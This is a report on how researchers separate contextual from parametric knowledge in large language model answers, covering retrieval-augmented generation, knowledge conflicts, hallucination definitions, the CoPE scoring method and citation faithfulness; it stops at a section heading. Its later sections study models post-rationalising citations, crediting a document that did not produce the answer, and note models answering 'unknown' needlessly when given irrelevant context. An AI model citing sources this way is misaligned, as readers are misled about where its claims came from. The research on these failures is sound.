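# Contextual and Parametric Knowledge in the Outputs of Large Language Models

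## Where a language model's statements can come from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. When it answers a question, some of its statements follow from the text it received, such as an attached report, and others go beyond that text. Researchers call the first kind contextual knowledge and the second parametric knowledge, but they disagree on the boundary between them.

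Suppose a user types "Tell me about Boeing 717" and attaches nothing. A model might answer that the 717 is a twin-engine jet airliner, that Boeing built 156 of them, and that production ended in 2006. These statements are all true, but nothing in the user's message supports them.

Now give the model a short document as well. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their document had four sentences: the 717 is a jet airliner, it has two engines, it is a twinjet, and it has two columns of seats. GPT-4o's answer included all four points and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. The document has nothing on passenger numbers, so the 117 must have another origin. (As a maximum it is also too low: the 717 can seat 134.)

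The statement about the two engines appears in both answers, so its source is hard to determine. The document supports it in the second answer, but the model may not have needed the document, since it can produce the statement without it.

### The basic terms

The usual explanation for the 117 is that it comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Nobody can look up aircraft seating in the parameters as they could in a table. But a model given only the words "The capital of France is" will continue with "Paris", and since it has no document to draw on, the parameters must account for the answer.

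The context is all the text a model receives for one request, including the instructions, the question and any supplied documents. If a user writes only "I am 70, which vaccines should I ask about?", the context contains the user's age but no documents. Experimenters often use the word to mean only the supplied passage.

In many systems, software fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For a question such as "Who is the President of Peru?", their system found the chunks that matched it most closely, joined each to the question, and had a language model write an answer from the result.

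A document supports a statement if it entails the statement, meaning that a reader who accepts the document must also accept the statement. "The Boeing 717 has two engines" entails that it has more than one engine, contradicts that it has four, and leaves open whether the engines are noisy. FEVER, a fact-checking test that Lewis and colleagues also used, has the same three outcomes: Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or does not have enough information. Entailment does not require the text to be true, so a passage that falsely says Brazil borders Belarus still entails that Brazil borders Belarus.

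Most sentences contain several pieces of information, and a document may support only some of them. Researchers therefore split answers into atomic statements, each containing one piece. For example, "Mariah Carey, born on March 27, 1969, in Huntington, New York" becomes one statement about the date and another about the place. Tao and colleagues used GPT-4o to split the answers, then checked 1,000 of the results by hand and found 12 faulty. In one case, a sentence about how Denmark fought on the losing side in the Napoleonic wars and lost Norway to Sweden became a statement that Norway had been on the losing side.

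A natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that scores whether one text entails another, then compares each statement with the context. In the 2024 experiments, scores ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the cut-off at 0.5 after three annotators had looked at borderline cases. "The Boeing 717 is equipped with two engines" counts as contextual, while the claim about 117 passengers counts as parametric. An answer's CK score is the percentage of its atomic statements that the context entails. The NLI model can be wrong, so its scores are only estimates of entailment.

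A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts the answer the model would give without it, as when a passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Conflicts allow clean experiments because the answer shows which source the model used, but they are a special case. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) also distinguish context that confirms what the model would answer without it, context that supplies missing information, and context that is irrelevant to the question. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that conflicts are rare in the text that retrieval systems return in practice.

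### How the distinction arose, 2019 to 2022

The terms "contextual" and "parametric" come from four experiments in which "parametric" literally meant stored in the model's parameters. The models were small by present standards, and the later ones were specially trained to return short answers. Their scores are out of date, but the experimental designs are still in use.

The earliest of the four, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), tested models without documents. It gave them sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as "knowing" a fact if it filled the gap correctly. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average. It scored 74.5% on facts such as capital cities, where each subject has one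 answer and each answer one subject, but 24.3% where a subject can have several answers and an answer several subjects. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just above the correct answer, Florence.

Petroni and colleagues warned that a model could answer correctly merely because it had learned which names tend to occur together. Later work supported this warning. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a 2021 review, reports findings that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to the prompts, and that the model could get some answers from superficial cues in the wording. So even when an answer can only have come from the parameters, it may not reflect stored knowledge of the fact.

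Lewis and colleagues distinguished between parametric memory, the parameters of their text generator BART, and non-parametric memory, a searchable Wikipedia index. Anyone can replace the index without retraining the model. To demonstrate this, they listed 82 offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the model who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from each date.

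| Index in use | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

For these questions the answers mostly followed the index, but elsewhere the parameters seem to have contributed more. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer. This suggests that some answers came from the parameters, though a document can hold clues to an answer without containing it. A *Jeopardy!*-style clue about Hemingway is stronger evidence. The retrieved documents strongly influenced the first word of each book title but had much less effect on the rest, and BART on its own could complete "The Sun" to "The Sun Also Rises". The system may therefore take the start of a title from a document and the rest from its parameters.

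Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set the two sources against each other. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and asked again. With "Germany" in the passage, the model answered that the United States fought Germany in the First World War. With "Taiwan" in its place, the model still answered Germany. To summarise many such cases they defined a memorization ratio. Write *o* for the share of questions that get the original answer and *s* for the share that get the substitute. The ratio is then

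$$\frac{o}{o + s}$$

If 20 of 100 answers are original, 50 are substitutes and 30 are neither, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. This excludes the 30 other answers, many of which reflect simple confusion.

When passages were altered to contain a substitute answer, a model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and gave the original answer from memory in up to 20% of cases. For a model trained on news questions, the latter figure reached 75%. Original answers became more common relative to substitutes as model size rose from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Some of the failures may be due to the altered passages themselves, since human readers picked out the intended answer in 82% of them, against 91% of the originals. Training also made a large difference to how often models answered from memory. Including altered passages in the training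 data reduced such answers to negligible levels. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, a follow-up from 2022, found them in fewer than 3.6% of Natural Questions cases when the model had trained on several passages per question and retrieval was good.

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, tried to get both answers out of one model. They trained it to give a contextual answer and a parametric answer to every question, using four kinds of example. For "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?" these were:

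| Passage supplied | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's seven neighbours | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same passage with "Brazil" for "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| An unrelated passage about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

After this training, an 11-billion-parameter model's contextual answer matched the altered passage 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model with ordinary training. On altered passages, its contextual and parametric answers were the same in only 18.5% of cases. A model trained without the empty and unrelated passages gave the same answer for both in 92.5% of cases.

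The model's contextual and parametric answers may not have been fully separate. When asked about "the guy" on the television show *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model gave Scott Disick as its parametric answer. When Neeman and colleagues changed only a name in the passage, the parametric answer changed to Kanye West, so it depended on the passage as well. In a footnote, they concede that "knowledge" may be an anthropomorphic word for what a text predictor has, but they keep it because it is useful and widely used.

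More recent models often err in the opposite direction. Cheng and colleagues found that they tend not to use their own knowledge whenever they are given a document, even an irrelevant one. In one test with irrelevant context, GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 50.4% of questions; telling it to trust itself reduced this to 13.5%. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, swapped names throughout the context and found that the share of GPT-4o's statements entailed by the context fell only slightly, from 72.1% to 69.4%. The distinction between contextual and parametric knowledge is still used, but engineers now deliberately turn contextual knowledge into parametric knowledge. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to train retrieved information into a parametric memory, so that the model can later use a fact it was given in context during training without retrieving it again.

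### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Much of this literature describes its subject as hallucination, and the word has two meanings that can give opposite verdicts on the same sentence.

In the older sense, a hallucination is output that the source does not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the term to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article was about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This was an intrinsic hallucination, meaning that it contradicted or misrepresented material in the article. Another summary dated the election to 2016. The year was right, but the article did not mention it, so this was an extrinsic hallucination, meaning that it added information from outside the article.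 Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. They called the rest, which were true, "factual hallucinations" and accepted them where they improved the summary.

As people began to ask models questions without supplying a source, "hallucination" came to mean a statement that is false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces this change and gives an example in which the context says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

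Papers have since given the same labels conflicting meanings. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) still uses "factual hallucination" for something true that the source does not contain, while *HalluScore* (2026) uses it for an answer that contradicts verified facts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates "factuality hallucination", which conflicts with world knowledge, from "faithfulness hallucination", which goes beyond the prompt or the retrieved text. Liu and colleagues would keep the single word and require evaluators to state what they are measuring against and which source takes precedence in a conflict. That would help, but every reader would have to look up that statement first. Their proposal also counts only false claims as hallucinations, so an addition like "2016" may be classed only as "unknown", depending on whether the evaluator treats the source as complete.

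From here on, this report uses two plainer terms instead of the word. A statement is grounded if the supplied context supports it, even if the context is false. It is factually correct if it is true of the world, even if the context doesn't contain it. In the mayoral summary, the year 2016 is factually correct but not grounded, and the figure of 117 seats is neither.

### Three views of what makes a statement contextual

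The statement about the two engines is still hard to classify, because the document supports it but the model could have produced it without the document. Tao and colleagues (2025) adopted a behavioural definition, under which a statement is contextual if the context entails it, and everything else the model outputs is parametric, wherever it came from. A rival definition counts a statement as contextual only if changing the relevant part of the document would have changed the statement. Other researchers examine the model's internal states and count a statement as contextual if the states that produced it show that it came from the context.

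## First view: a statement is contextual if the context entails it

In 2024, Tao and colleagues counted a sentence as parametric if the context did not entail it, but they still described parametric knowledge (PK) as encoded in the model's parameters. In 2025, Tao and colleagues dropped the claim about storage, leaving a behavioural definition that separates contextual knowledge (CK) from PK only by whether the context entails the statement. This definition does not distinguish between the memorised facts, generalisations and new inferences that PK may include.

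On this view, whether a statement is contextual or parametric depends on the context it is paired with. "The Boeing 717 has two engines" is parametric if the user attaches nothing and contextual if the user attaches the four-sentence document. This holds even if the same process inside the model produced the sentence both times.

The definition's main practical advantage is that anyone can apply it. It requires only the context and the answer, so it works even for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose parameters users cannot inspect. It also works when the context and the model's memory agree, as they usually do. Longpre and colleagues had to plant false names in the context to see which source a model followed. Their method also classified each short answer as a whole, whereas entailment can be checked separately for every statement in a long answer.

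Readers can also check whether a statement meets this definition. A doctor who receives a summary of a patient's record can compare each sentence with the record. If the summary mentions a penicillin allergy and the record does not, the doctor needs another source to confirm the allergy, regardless of how the model produced the statement.

Showing that the context supports a statement does little to explain why the model produced it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make this point about corroborating sources in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, which distinguishes such sources from training data that contributed to an output. Defenders of the behavioural definition accept this limit, but defenders of the second view do not.

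### The "According to P, s" test

Before the CK score, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test of this idea for human judges in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

Their main example concerns George Harrison. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and says that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. It does not give his age at the time, but it is still reasonable to say that, according to the paragraph, he was 25, because a reader can work this out from the dates.

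A sentence must make sense on its own before anyone can test it. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader cannot tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it leaves out when. In a conversation, the earlier turns usually supply the missing details. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test an explicature, the linguistic term for a paraphrase that keeps the sentence's meaning but includes those details.

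Their annotators first read the model's output without the source and said whether they could understand all of it. The source was hidden because people who can see it tend to use it to fill in what the output leaves unclear. The annotators then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. Five annotators judged each example under strict instructions, so misleading wording or a slightly changed detail counted as a failure. In one test, a small version of Google's T5 model answered questions from a passage. The annotators found 43% of its answers interpretable, and 82.6% of those attributable.

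An output with one unsupported detail fails this test but can still get partial credit from a CK score. Neither approach measures whether the output is true. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

Some cases are hard to judge even for careful people. Suppose a source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. No sharp line separates the knowledge a reader needs to understand a source from knowledge that adds to it, and annotators disagree about where to draw it.

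Omissions raise a similar problem. A list of the airlines that fly the 717 entails that an unlisted airline does not fly it only if the reader takes the list to be complete. *Not What You Meant* (2026) compares one convention for interpreting omissions to the presumption of innocence, under which a failure to prove guilt is enough to conclude innocence. The same text can therefore support different conclusions under different readings of negation, and a definition based on entailment has to assume one of those readings.

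### How CoPE scores an answer

In 2025, Tao and colleagues presented their scoring procedure as CoPE, short for Context and Parametric Evaluation. It replaces the human judges with software.

GPT-4o first splits both the context and the answer into atomic statements. Its instructions include separate passes to remove commas, to remove "and" and "or", and to separate dates from events. In the 2024 version, the instructions for Wikipedia articles also had a pass that replaced pronouns with the name of the topic, but Tao and colleagues left it out of the instructions for answers. A statement from an answer, such as "It has two engines", could therefore reach the classifier with no indication of what "it" refers to, a problem that explicatures solve.

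INFUSE, a method from *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024), then scores each statement in the answer. For every sentence of the context, an NLI model scores how strongly the sentence entails the statement and how strongly the statement entails the sentence. INFUSE ranks the context sentences by the sum of these two scores. It starts with the top sentence and adds the others one at a time until the probability that the statement is "neutral" (neither entailed nor contradicted by the selected sentences) stops falling. It then discards the last addition and takes the entailment score for the sentences it has kept. INFUSE can therefore combine evidence from several sentences. For example, "The Boeing 717 is a jet airliner" and "The Boeing 717 has two engines" together entail that the 717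 is a twinjet.

The final score should depend only on whether the context entails the statement, because entailment in the reverse direction is not support. For example, "The Boeing 717 has two Rolls-Royce engines" entails the document's sentence about two engines, but the document does not entail anything about Rolls-Royce. A score that credited the reverse direction could class this addition as contextual. In INFUSE as Zhang and colleagues published it, the reverse direction affects only the ranking, and the final score measures entailment from context to statement. Tao and colleagues write that they adapted INFUSE to aggregate scores in both directions, to catch rephrasings and weaker forms of entailment, but they do not say whether the reverse direction affects their final score.

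Next comes the threshold. In 2024 a statement counted as contextual if it scored above 0.5, using an NLI model that handled only English. The 2025 version uses a multilingual model, so that it can also handle Spanish and Danish, and a threshold of 0.7. If an answer has *n* atomic statements *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, and *C* is the context, then

$$\mathrm{CK} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C \text{ entails } S_i)}{n} \times 100$$

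The symbol 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The PK score is 100 − CK.

Split in the most natural way, GPT-4o's answer about the Boeing 717 has five statements.

| Statement in the answer | Support in the document | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The Boeing 717 is a jet airliner | Same statement | Contextual |
| The Boeing 717 has two engines | Same statement | Contextual |
| The Boeing 717 is a twinjet | Same statement | Contextual |
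| The Boeing 717 has two columns of seats | Same statement | Contextual |
| The Boeing 717 can accommodate up to 117 passengers | None | Parametric |

The CK score is 4/5 × 100 = 80, and the PK score is 20. Correcting 117 to 134 would make the last statement true but would not change the scores, because the document does not give a passenger capacity.

The score depends on how the answer is split into statements. GPT-4o wrote that the two engines classify the aircraft as a twinjet. A stricter splitter might list this as a sixth statement, "Having two engines makes the 717 a twinjet". The document says that the 717 has two engines and that it is a twinjet, but does not connect the two facts. If the classifier rejected the sixth statement, the score for the same answer would fall to 4/6 × 100, or about 67.

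CoPE also measures which parts of the context reappear in the answer. It divides the context into segments and computes a recall score for each segment *Q*_q:

$$\mathrm{CR}_q = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(Q_q \text{ entails } S_i)}{|Q_q|}$$

Here |*Q*_q| is the number of sentences in the segment. Recall can exceed 100% because the formula counts statements in the answer but divides by sentences in the context. If we divide the Boeing document into four segments of one sentence each, the third, "The Boeing 717 is a twinjet", entails both the statement about the twinjet and the statement about two engines, so its recall is 2/1, or 200%. The 2024 procedure avoids this by checking instead whether the answer entails each sentence of the context, so no segment's recall can exceed 100%.

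From these recall scores, Tao and colleagues conclude that models neglect the later parts of a context. Such findings may depend on the method. In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of model, a cross-encoder, to trace the content of summaries to source documents. They found that language models use all positions more effectively than researchers had assumed.

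### How well the validation supports the scores

Tao and colleagues report a classification error below 0.5% for CoPE, but the checks behind this figure are weaker than readers might expect from such a low error. CoPE would be almost perfect if the figure held for ordinary answers.

When the team replaced the English NLI model with a multilingual one, they tried several thresholds and kept 0.7 because it best reproduced the distribution of CK and PK in the 2024 experiments. This makes the two sets of results comparable, but if the 2024 classifier systematically accepted unsupported statements, the new threshold would preserve that error. The only human judgement behind either threshold came from the three annotators in 2024.

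The paper describes the accuracy check, which used artificial answers, in two different ways. In the main text, each context contained 15 contextual and 5 parametric statements. In the appendix, the answers consisted of 10 contextual statements and 5 from unrelated topics, so a perfect classifier would give a CK score of 66.66. The main text also mentions three checks on the threshold but describes only two. These may be editing errors, but they make it unclear which test produced the 0.5% figure.

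The appendix gives these results:

| Language | Answers tested | Target CK score | Average CK score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 66.66 | 66.94 | 1.32 |
| Spanish | 98 | 66.66 | 66.97 | 1.39 |
| Danish | 98 | 66.66 | 66.89 | 1.27 |

All three averages lie within about 0.3 points of the target, so "error" in the main text may mean the gap between the average and the target, which is different from the share of statements that CoPE misclassified. For example, if CoPE wrongly rejects one contextual statement and wrongly accepts one unrelated statement, the answer still has 10 accepted statements out of 15, and its score is exactly on target.

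The standard deviations limit how much errors can have cancelled out between answers. One statement in 15 is worth 6.67 points, so the scores would have varied more if many answers had been one statement too high and many others one too low. The English figures are about what one would expect if four or five of the 109 answers had one extra statement accepted and the rest were on target. Errors could still have cancelled out within an answer. A count of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements would show whether they did, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations.

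The larger weakness is that the parametric statements are unrelated to the document. A sentence about Mariah Carey's birthplace is easy to reject when the document is about the Boeing 717. In real answers, the additions are about the same topic as the document, as when "up to 117 passengers" follows a remark about columns of seats. In the 2024 experiments, contextual and parametric sentences in the same answer were also close in meaning, with a similarity score of about 0.6 when the context was long. CoPE's accuracy on unrelated sentences is therefore probably an upper limit on its accuracy on real additions.

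Tao and colleagues reply to some of these worries that their findings barely change when they remove the doubtful cases. In 2025 they deleted every statement that scored between 0.4 and 0.8, and the trends across models, languages and context lengths remained. In 2024 they had done the same for scores between 0.3 and 0.7. About 10% of sentences had fallen in an ambiguous middle range. They also found similar patterns with simpler measures based on shared words.

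This is good evidence that the trends do not depend on the exact threshold, but the filtering does not remove confident mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that INFUSE gave some unfaithful summary sentences scores close to 1, mostly when they copied much of the document's wording but changed a few words or their order. Measures based on shared words are likely to make the same mistake. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether retrieved passages contain a needed fact. Searching for the answer's wording gave a rate of 59.8%, while using a language model to judge whether the passages answered the question gave 49.1%.

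### How reliably classifiers judge entailment

Zhang and colleagues also tested INFUSE on harder cases than CoPE's, measuring how often it scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one. It averaged about 66% across seven kinds of summary, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better than the other methods they tried. Many of their documents were long, while CoPE's contexts have at most 50 short statements, so CoPE should do better. Long documents are difficult partly because NLI models usually learn from short texts. The supporting passages in common training sets average between 16 and 80 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,566 for the documents in Zhang and colleagues' new benchmark.

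NLI models are known to be weak on claims that need several sentences of evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, each with five sentences of evidence. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or was not enough to tell. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weighs the three answers equally, an NLI model from the same family as CoPE's scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, a small general-purpose language model, scored 0.79.

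Much of that gap probably comes from how the team combined the NLI model's scores. The model scored one sentence at a time, and the final rule ignored the neutral scores. It compared only the shares of evidence for and against the claim, which add up to 1, and chose whichever reached 0.52. The rule could therefore return "not enough evidence" only when both shares fell between 0.48 and 0.52, although 1,025 of the claims should have received this label. The team had tuned the rule on data that contained no such claims. CoPE combines sentences better, but its accuracy check has a milder form of the same fault, because it included no unsupported statements of the difficult kind.

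Arithmetic remains hard even for classifiers built to check support. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, report that MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker, scored 77.4% on a standard collection of claims and documents. They then turned school mathematics problems into documents and claims that a checker could judge correctly only by doing a calculation. MiniCheck got 51.3% of these right, where guessing would give 50%. A version of their own checker trained on such problems reached 61.0%. A classifier of this kind could not be trusted to accept a correct sum, such as the 558 minutes of *The Lord of the Rings*, and might class it as parametric although the context entails it.

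Larger models do better with numbers but still make surprising errors. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) changed the numbers in true claims to make them false, then gave models the altered claims along with the correct evidence. For example, they changed "3.5%" to "six percent" in a claim about how far US unemployment had fallen. The table shows how often two commercial models rejected the altered claims.

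| Change to the number | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Random value of the same length | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Different value, changed between digits and words | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Inverted value | 39.2% | 53.9% |
| Digits replaced with # symbols | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| All changes, including two not listed | 74.0% | 73.9% |

The totals make the models look worse than they are. A claim whose number has become "###" is incomplete, and it is debatable whether a checker should call it false. Without these claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's total would be about 87%. The result for inverted values is more worrying, although it is based on only 52 claims.

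Aarnes and Setty also show that an easy test can be misleading. When they trained Qwen3 8B only on unaltered claims, it correctly classified 95.8% of unaltered true claims but only 8.7% of the altered ones. The best version trained on altered claims classified 98.7% of them correctly. Small classifiers can therefore learn to handle numbers, but checking whether they have requires a test with nearly correct numbers.

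Negation causes similar problems. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that BERT-large, an older model, correctly judged 50% to 68% of sentence pairs with added negations, depending on the dataset. Further training on predicting whether one sentence follows another raised the lowest of these figures only from 50.0% to 52.7%, though it helped much more on another dataset. Newer checkers also make errors with negation. Rao and colleagues found that 32.8% of their own checker's mistakes on scientific claims involved negation or time.

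For a CK score, the most important mistake is accepting a statement that the context neither entails nor contradicts, because a parametric addition is then counted as contextual. Language models used as judges are prone to this mistake. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that on legal texts they often labelled neutral statements as entailed but rarely confused entailment with contradiction. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 400 pairs of claims and answers. The judge scored 0.95 out of 1 where the answer agreed with the claim and 0.93 where it disagreed, but 0.80 where it was neutral.

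Other errors lower the score. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often rejected claims only because a number had been rounded, until the researchers told it to allow small differences. Whether "about 120" follows from "117" depends partly on convention, so some of these disagreements would remain even with a perfect classifier.

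A judge's instructions can settle such conventions in advance. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks clinical claims against quotations from guidelines. The judge may use the question to learn which patient the claim concerns, but only the quotation counts as evidence. This is narrower than Tao and colleagues' wording, which counts a patient's age in the question as context that can entail a statement in the answer. When two verdicts are equally justified, the judge must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

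These errors matter less for averages than for single statements. Suppose the context entails 70 of 100 statements, and a classifier wrongly rejects 7 of them and wrongly accepts 6 of the other 30. The resulting CK score is 69, only one point below the true score, but 13 statements are misclassified. A doctor who relies on the classifier to flag unsupported advice would miss a fifth of it.

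## Second view: a statement is contextual if it depends on the context

On the second view, GPT-4o's statement about the Boeing 717's two engines is contextual only if a different document would have led to a different statement. The difference between support and dependence matters when documents change. Suppose a hospital revises the recommended dose in a guideline and gives the model the new version. A model that took the old dose from the guideline will now give the new one, but a model that repeated a dose from its training, which happened to match the old guideline, may still give the old one. Both models would have passed a check for support before the revision, because their answers agreed with the guideline.

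Worledge and colleagues call these two relations corroborative and contributive attribution. A source corroborates an output if it contains the same words, paraphrases them or entails them, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence from any model. A source contributes to an output if the output's content would have been different without it. Suppose a model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to this answer if the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" without it, but not if the model would have answered "3,475,000 metres", because the content is the same.

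Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data, so they compare the model with one trained without the source. Other researchers later applied the idea to the context, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) explain in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. Testing contribution from the context takes much less computation, because an experimenter can delete or edit a document and ask the question again without retraining the model.

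### Faithful citations and the Berlin example

Many retrieval systems cite a document for each statement, and readers tend to assume that the statement came from there. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
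3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The second condition is the first view's test, so this definition adds a causal requirement to entailment and does not replace it.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. It has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it answers from memory and then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. A model that answers from memory could also cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it. A reader can catch that mistake by opening the document, but can't tell the faithful citation from the correct,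 post-rationalised one because they look the same.

Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations are unfaithful by design. When a model writes the answer and citations together, it is harder to tell whether the citations are faithful.

Wallat and colleagues propose two checks that any faithful citation should pass. First, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Second, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or the process that produced it, for instance by making the model switch to another document or to its memory. Because the process can change without the statement changing, an unchanged answer can't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. If an experimenter edits the cited document and the model still answers "Berlin", it may have used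 the document the first time and its memory the second.

### What inserted phrases can show

Wallat and colleagues ran an experiment based on the first check. For each question, they gave five Wikipedia passages to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. From each answer they took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different document. They then asked the question again. If the model cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalisation, because a bare phrase is not evidence for anything.

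| Document that received the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12% is 116 of 936 cases. The new answers repeated the original phrase only 63% to 70% of the time, and without that repetition Wallat and colleagues could not tell whether the citation was for the same statement.

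These results show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document. Ordinary documents don't have stray phrases pasted into them, so the results don't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the wording of the paper's abstract comes close to that claim. The results also don't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have read "Emperor penguin" in the right document and then cited every document that contained the phrase. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that the insertion did not change how the model arrived at its answer.

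In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

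When they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the citation moved there in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions. The rate was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but the citation moved in 145 of 1,123 cases across the three sets, which is closer to one in eight. All these rates are far below 57%, but it is hard to say why because the two experiments differ in model, phrase length and citation rules.

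Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original experiment lacked, in which they left the phrase out. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered document somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%). Without the planted phrase, it cited the same document in all 69, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected documents it was already citing. When they counted only citations for the statement in question, the figure fell from 58 to 9. Wallat and colleagues also describe looking for citations of the original statement, so their 55% should be less inflated than the 84%.

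A moved citation can be read more charitably. The model had instructions to answer from the passages, and after the insertion the altered passage does contain the words. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end brought it close to stating the claim. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of their cases fit this reading.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation for why citations follow words. They examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" Whether it cited a document depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the document and the question, and much less on the model's internal representation of the answer. They suggest that citing can run in parallel with answering. If so, a misplaced citation is weak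 evidence about where the answer came from.

### Replacing a fact in the passages

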